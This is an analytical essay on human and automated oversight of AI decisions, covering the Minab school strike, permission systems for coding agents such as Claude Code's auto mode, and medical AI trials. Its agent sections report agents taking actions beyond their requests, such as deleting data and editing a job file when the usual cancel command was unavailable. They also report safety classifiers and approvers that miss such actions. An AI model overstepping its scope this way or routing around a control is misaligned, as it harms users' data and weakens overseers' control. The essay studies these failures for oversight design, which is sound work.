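On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. US officials have confirmed American involvement to reporters, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

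For the people who died, r(t) was zero from the moment of impact. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Only a check before the launch could have prevented the deaths, whereas a welfare office that found its mistakes within hours could repair nearly all the harm.

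The US had years to correct its records before the strike. Its databases listed the compound as a military site, but walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who assembled the strike never received the notes.

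The final checks were also limited. The regional command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to confirm each one. A delay might have made the attack less of a surprise, but the building would still have been there the next day. When S is measured in lives and the harm can't be repaired, even a small chance of error can justify a hold.

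How much AI contributed is less clear. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps select targets. Sources told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and that Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why they thought it would.

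The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* summarises a somewhat different account from CNN's sources. They described alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and said people ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. If both accounts are right, some staff ignored warnings they received, while others relied on warnings that never came. These failures need different remedies, and anonymous accounts are not enough to establish how much each contributed.

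Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests an automated check before approval was feasible, but does not show that it would have caught the error at Minab.

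The military also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He also argued that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines, because a human kept the final decision (Krishan, 2026, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). The retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*).

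They may well be right, but every failure the officials described could have happened even if a human made the decision. The person who approved the target could have had full authority to reject it and still lacked the analyst's notes, a recent image or the time to look for either.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, top officials planned to withhold it until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The UN mission published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack and had failed to do everything feasible to verify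 the target.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in failing to check the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. Without such checks, he said, a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

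## Approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who oversees an AI agent may have to judge hundreds of actions in a single task, almost all of them harmless, while a caseworker who reviews a stopped payment judges only one recommendation.

Suppose the welfare department's software team asks a coding agent, which writes and runs software, to fix the program that sends letters to claimants. The agent reads 200 files, edits 30 and runs 70 commands. One command deletes a table of addresses that the agent has mistaken for test data. If a developer has to decide whether to approve each action and spends 20 seconds on each, she needs an hour and 40 minutes and should reject only one of the 300 actions.

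Small risks also add up over a long task. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious harm, a task with 300 actions has about a 26% chance of at least one such harm (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰).

Checking the finished work is not enough to catch these harms. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code, so the repaired letter program might look perfect even though the addresses are gone.

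### Four ways to control an agent

| Method | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Approves or refuses each action as it comes up | She may stop reading them |
| Plan approval | Approves a plan before the work starts | The agent may depart from the plan |
| List of forbidden actions | Writes rules in advance that block certain actions | The list covers only what someone thought of |
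| Automatic check | Steps in when the check has blocked the agent repeatedly | She never sees harmful actions that the check allows |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. But by June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

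People examine plans more closely than single prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single prompts. A plan covers many actions with one decision, and the developer can compare it with what she wants. She may reject a plan simply because it is clumsy or incomplete, even if it isn't dangerous. A sensible plan can also lead to bad actions. For example, "Repair the letter program and clear old test data" doesn't specify which table the agent will later treat as test data.

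A rule that forbids an action doesn't rely on someone paying attention when the agent attempts it. According to Anthropic's documentation, such a rule applies in every mode of Claude Code, including the one that bypasses permission prompts. The department could forbid all commands that touch the live claimant database, but this would fail if the agent could get the same result by a route that the rule doesn't cover.

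### How an automatic check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that sorts Claude Code's actions into three groups. Actions that only read information go ahead. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because a developer can inspect and undo them later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks them.

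The classifier first runs a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower stage that rechecks whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't affect its decision.

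When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. If no person is available, it ends the session.

False alarms would rarely trigger this rule in ordinary work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need to take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty mistaken blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. But the rule counts only blocks, so if the classifier allows the command that deletes the addresses, the count stays at zero and nobody alerts the developer.

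Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar system. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network. When it needs to go beyond the sandbox, a second agent can review the request in place of the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that sessions with this system stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

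In Baum and Laux's terms, the automatic check takes over the gate and the person keeps only a switch. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. It has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### The study of 1,053 testers

Before the change, Anthropic compared auto mode with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they would be evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, in effect a seeded error. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked.

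The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other two figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. A person clicking through prompts would have added very little as a second reviewer.

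The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue. In a task with 300 prompts, 250 come after the fiftieth. But if the dangerous command's timing wasn't random, part of the drop may reflect which testers had long sessions, since those who clicked through prompts quickly may have reached the fiftieth more often.

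The study took place in a test environment, and the testers had no project of their own at risk. A developer protecting her own company's database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than a developer working alone.

Each tester also saw only one altered prompt, so the study can't show whether one tester in seven is reliably alert or every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven. An organisation could try to find and assign reliably alert people if they exist, but choosing better reviewers would achieve little if everyone is equally likely to miss a dangerous command.

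Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the result applies to obviously dangerous commands. But the gap is too large for these limits to explain easily. Even if developers were three times as alert on their own projects as in the test, they would catch about 41% of such commands, less than half the share auto mode caught.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Anthropic reports that none of 720 such attacks, run by an outside company, succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

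### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to this use of their data, and had an AI model grade them on two scales. One measured how explicitly the user had asked for an action. The other measured the severity of the harm from 0 to 10:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
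| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Serious harm to a live system | Deleting rows from a live database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of a company's source code |

Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more for severity and that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

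This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode. People who work on live systems may prefer to approve actions themselves, and the same mistake does more damage on a live system than in a prototype.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the percentages depend partly on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 24 involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If they flagged 1,000 sessions in total for auto mode but only 381 for manual approval, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This example is invented, but the published percentages can't rule out something similar. The published percentages do show that serious unrequested harm can happen in sessions where a person approves the actions.

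### Requests that leave room for doubt

The tester study used commands that anyone could recognise as dangerous, but other actions are wrong only because they aren't what the user meant. Deleting old files may be fine if they belong to the user but a serious mistake if they belong to a colleague.

In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

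*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found far more misses. The researchers ran the test in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 128 requests for routine jobs such as cancelling old computing tasks or deleting old files. Many requests were vague, and the right targets were next to similar ones that the agent had to leave alone. A fixed rule determined which targets each request covered.

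The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%). Of the 142, 51 were file edits, which never reach the classifier. The classifier received the other 91 and allowed 64 of them (70%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 actions it received that were within the request (32%).

When the usual command for cancelling a job was unavailable, the agent sometimes cancelled the job by editing the file that listed the jobs. This shows a gap in the design, and a list of forbidden commands would have the same gap.

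Ji and colleagues deliberately made the requests ambiguous and used simulated systems, so the 81% is not an estimate for everyday work. They also used an AI model to identify which actions were out of bounds, though a person who checked 50 of its classifications agreed with 44.

Newer versions still struggle with these tasks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests on three products in November 2026:

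| Product and version | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.311 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex 0.164.0 | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code 0.26.1 | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Much of the problem was that the requests lacked necessary information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope and reran the checks, the checks approved 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%. They also blocked fewer permitted actions. Switching to stronger models did not reliably help.

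The sentence stating the scope had an even larger effect on the agents themselves. In 384 new runs that included it from the start, the agents attempted no out-of-scope actions. Yang and colleagues wrote these sentences from the answer key, so they were complete, which a busy user's instructions rarely are.

A person may have an advantage over an automatic check here, because she knows what she meant. Neither study tested whether people would use that knowledge when a prompt appeared. The results suggest using it earlier. For example, before the agent starts on the letter program, the developer could write: "Change only the letter program. Do not delete or alter claimant data."

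Even a command the user asked for can have unexpected effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a requested database update that also removed three tables. Auto mode allowed it. The paper proposes giving the approver a short report of what the command does in a sandbox. In this case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough reason to block the command. Half of the reports were under one kilobyte, or roughly one or two paragraphs. The approver in this test was an AI, but a developer could also read a report that short.

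### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. They rarely spent much time watching. Most preferred to split a large task into small pieces and check each piece when it was finished.

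The agents produced more code than the developers could read closely, so the developers relied on shortcuts. They treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries for signs of trouble. They also tended to trust the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know. A developer relying on these shortcuts would miss the deleted addresses if the plan mentioned only "test data" and the tests covered only the letter program.

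Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks. Not watching an agent work may be riskier now that agents run for hours.

In a larger survey in August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers directly about approvals. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be chance. Someone who reads every line of the repaired letter program may therefore still approve, without close review, the command that deletes the addresses.

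Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they might need to do because heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

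Developers who inspected a "diff", a display of exactly what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of risky action without close review. This is consistent with the case for effect reports, which, like diffs, give the reviewer something concrete to check.

In the survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. *Hedwig* (2026) reports that 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones.

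### Designing agents around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities needed to oversee them. As the agent does more of the work, the developer gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, so she is least prepared when the agent most needs correcting. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Under the rule about three blocks in a row, for example, the developer gets control back after hours without a prompt, just when something has gone wrong, and first has to work out what the agent has been doing.

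They also warn of a feedback loop. Tired reviewers may approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If companies then train agents on those approvals, the agents may produce more such summaries, which would make reviewers even less careful. This is a hypothesis, and the paper includes no measurements of it.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers of agents, and the organisations that use them, to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Their proposals include:

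- limits on what the agent may do alone, so that approvals are few and worth reading;
- grouping related actions so that a person can review them as one change;
- prompts at risky moments that ask what an approval depends on;
- planted errors, with a break, a change of task or retraining for reviewers who miss them;
- regular work without AI, to keep skills fresh;
- reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work.

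They acknowledge that tracking reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that an agent takes actions a person has to authorise while the task is still running, whereas a search engine returns results for her to judge. They also think agents are improving too fast for people's habits to catch up. They partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can mislead and that no screen can make up for a long shift or a reviewer who lacks the right expertise.

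The tester study partly supports this argument. A fall from 17% to 5% within a session is consistent with fatigue but isn't evidence of a lasting loss of skill. No one has tested the proposals together on people who oversee agents.

Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues would spare people most routine approvals. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Mitchell and colleagues are more concerned with whether people can still do this well once they have stopped reviewing everything else.

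The welfare department could combine the two. The developer would state the scope, approve the plan and forbid any command that touches live claimant data. An automatic check would handle routine actions, including file edits that affect more than code. She would personally approve each change to the live letter system, with a report of its effects. That might leave her five decisions instead of 300. At ten minutes each, they would take 50 minutes, half the time it would take to click through every prompt.

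## Trials in medicine

Most of the experiments described so far measured whether people notice an AI's mistakes, usually on written cases or in a test environment. A few large medical studies have followed real patients, so they can also measure harm.

### One radiologist or two in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI could decide which breast scans need two radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan.

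In the other group, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read each scan scoring 1 to 9, and two read each scan scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. This is a risk-based referral rule, but a radiologist still read every scan.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Some were visible on the scan and some grew later. The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the detection rates come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

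| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

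### Non-inferiority and the "12% reduction"

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This design is useful when the new method has another advantage, such as saving work. The researchers decide in advance how much worse they would accept. In MASAI this margin was 20%, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20.

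The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its standard for non-inferiority. The favourable estimate helped. If each group had had 88 interval cancers, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34 and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority.

The interval also includes 1, the value for no difference, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials.

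The 12% reduction in interval cancers is the MASAI trial's best single estimate, but the effect is not established. Gommers and colleagues wrote that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, about 11 times as many as MASAI had. AusDoc's headline nevertheless presents the reduction as a fact, and *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) describes "significant decreases" in interval cancers.

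The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These figures are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively, and they come from the same small set of cancers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among MASAI's first 80,033 participants, screening found about 1.2 times as many cancers in the AI group as in the comparison group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). In the full trial the ratio was 1.29, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.51, which is hard to explain by chance and suggests that the earlier difference may also have reflected a real effect.

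### More cancers found at screening

The rise in sensitivity (p = 0.031) is better supported than the fall in interval cancers, but sensitivity doesn't measure harm. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of about 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group.

Some of the other 65 cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, so those women got their diagnosis earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms. Doctors call finding such a cancer overdiagnosis. It leads to treatment the woman did not need, but it still raises the sensitivity figure. Chance could also account for part of the gap.

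An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That makes overdiagnosis less likely but doesn't rule it out. The trial's senior researcher, Kristina Lång, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" (*'A second set of eyes'*), though it is not a direct count of deaths.

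MASAI used one AI product, one make of mammography equipment and one round of screening at four Swedish sites. Within those limits, it gives good evidence that a screening programme can drop the second radiologist for most scans if it adds the AI, but no evidence about dropping both radiologists.

### An AI that prompts a second look

The PRAIM study in Germany used AI partly to check radiologists' decisions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group of 260,739 women, at least one of them used software with built-in AI.

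The radiologist read the scan before seeing any sign that the AI found it suspicious. If she called it normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious, a prompt appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she had to accept or reject it. Half the participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment also judged first, but they always saw the AI's answer afterward.

| Step | Scans | Share of the previous step |
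|---|---|---|
| The AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of all scans in the AI group |
| A radiologist had called it normal and saw the prompt | 2,233 | 56% |
| She accepted the prompt | 1,077 | 48% |
| The clinic recalled the woman for more tests | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

About one in 11 prompts led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second radiologist might have flagged some.

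Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts were right. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow up the women involved. If many of these women develop cancer in the next two or three years, the radiologists were too quick to dismiss the AI, but if few do, the rejections spared the women needless tests.

Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same in both groups. These figures are adjusted because the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it for scans that the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. This left the control group with more of the suspicious scans, and the team had to change its planned analysis.

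Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the adjustment more than doubles the difference. A check with a sham intervention found almost no remaining bias, but its margin of error was about 11 percentage points either way. Some of the team work for Vara, which makes the AI. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that AI support finds more cancers, although it covers more women, sites and types of equipment.

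More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers was 7.8%, which could be due to chance.

### What radiologists found in scans the AI had cleared

PRAIM also provides rare data on what radiologists add after an AI has tagged a scan as normal. The AI tagged 154,891 scans in its group this way. Radiologists read them anyway, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every three recalls that followed a prompt.

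Each reading took 39 seconds on average. If both radiologists took that long, they spent about 3,400 hours on these scans, or 170 hours for each cancer found.

Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Screening would have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, instead of 17.6% more. It would have recalled 15% fewer women than the control group and cut the reading work by more than half. Whether reading those scans is worthwhile depends on how a health service weighs 20 missed cancers against 1,885 needless recalls and thousands of hours that radiologists could spend on riskier scans.

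The figure of 20 may understate what a careful reader could find. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they opened the scan, and they typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 on one the AI left unclassified. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce needless recalls through automation bias. The same bias could make radiologists miss cancers.

In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The difference is consistent with the tag making readers less careful, but the numbers are small. Also, a radiologist who noticed something odd may have switched to the old software, which would have moved the case into the control group.

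### An AI that checks clinicians in Kenya

In primary care, one clinician usually makes the whole decision without a second reader. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has added an AI in that role. Penda's clinical officers, who have three years of academic training, see most patients without a doctor. The tool, AI Consult, is based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks their notes during the visit.

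The check runs when the clinician finishes typing the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert appears over the screen, and she must acknowledge it before she continues, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda chose those points. In early tests, the check ran only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. The clinician could still correct a prescription, but was less willing to do so.

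The first study covered 39,849 patient visits, some to clinicians with the tool and some to clinicians without it. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it.

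The 13% reduction in treatment errors reflects both the AI and a campaign by managers to get clinicians to respond to it. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert in both the AI group and the comparison group, where the AI ran without showing its alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and told them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. Their rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could be chance.

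The physicians also rated visits from the records alone. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so a visit could receive a better rating without any change in care. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group reported that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could also be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call.

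### The randomised trial of AI Consult

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues designed a second study to measure harm directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), they randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

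Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference is statistically significant.

The likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups attended different clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. An invented example shows how this can happen:

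| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 failures in 800 (3%) | 8 in 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 failure in 200 (0.5%) | 8 in 800 (1%) |
| Total | 25 in 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 in 1,000 (1.6%) |

The AI has better results in both clinics but worse results overall because it treats more of the sicker patients, so the adjusted figure is the better guide to the tool's effect. But Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that figure as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" before explaining that it was not significant. As with MASAI's 12%, the 23% is an estimate, and the true effect could easily be zero.

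Unlike MASAI, this trial had no non-inferiority margin. Agweyu and colleagues warn that seeing no difference does not show that the two arrangements are equally safe, especially for rare harms. They estimate that the tool's true effect is between 13 fewer and one more failure per 1,000 patients.

### How fewer errors can leave measured harm unchanged

The randomised trial again found better records. Expert physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the care appropriate were higher with the AI, by a factor of 1.74 for the diagnosis and 1.71 for the treatment plan. But the trial could not show that fewer patients came to harm.

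The formula for errors prevented needs one more term to explain this:

**Harms prevented = errors prevented × h**

h is the share of those errors that would have led to the harm the study counts. In primary care, h is probably small, because many patients have infections that clear up whatever the clinician does. About half of all visits in the first study contained a treatment error, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure.

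Suppose the tool prevents treatment errors in 72 of every 1,000 visits, as in the first study, and one in 50 of those errors (an invented figure) would have led to a failure within 14 days. The tool would then prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, or seven in the trial's AI group. A count of 100 failures can easily vary by ten in either direction by chance, so the trial would not detect a reduction of seven.

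The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. A tool that removes about one treatment error in eight is unlikely to have so large an effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

A short trial can also miss harms that appear later. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, can take years to cause a stroke. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the boy home, his cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and a trial like this one could have counted the visit as a success.

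Clinicians also didn't always act on the AI's advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Many of these responses in effect wrongly overrode the AI, which limited what the tool could achieve.

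Agweyu and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so there may have been less room for improvement than elsewhere. Clinicians in the two groups also worked in the same buildings and may have shared what they learned.

The tool may have improved the notes and little else, without reducing harm. The trial found no difference in antibiotic or malaria prescriptions, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, where a real change in care should eventually show up.

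### What each study isolates

| Study | What differed between the groups | What the study can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | AI scores and marks, with one or two readers, against two readers without AI | The effects of the score, the marks and the missing second reader |
| PRAIM | Two readers, at least one with AI, against two without | The effects of the prompt and the "normal" tag, and any bias left after adjustment |
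| First AI Consult study | Clinicians with the tool and coaching, against clinicians without | The effects of the tool and the coaching, and better care from better notes |
| AI Consult trial | Clinicians with the tool, against clinicians without | A weak tool from good advice that clinicians ignored |

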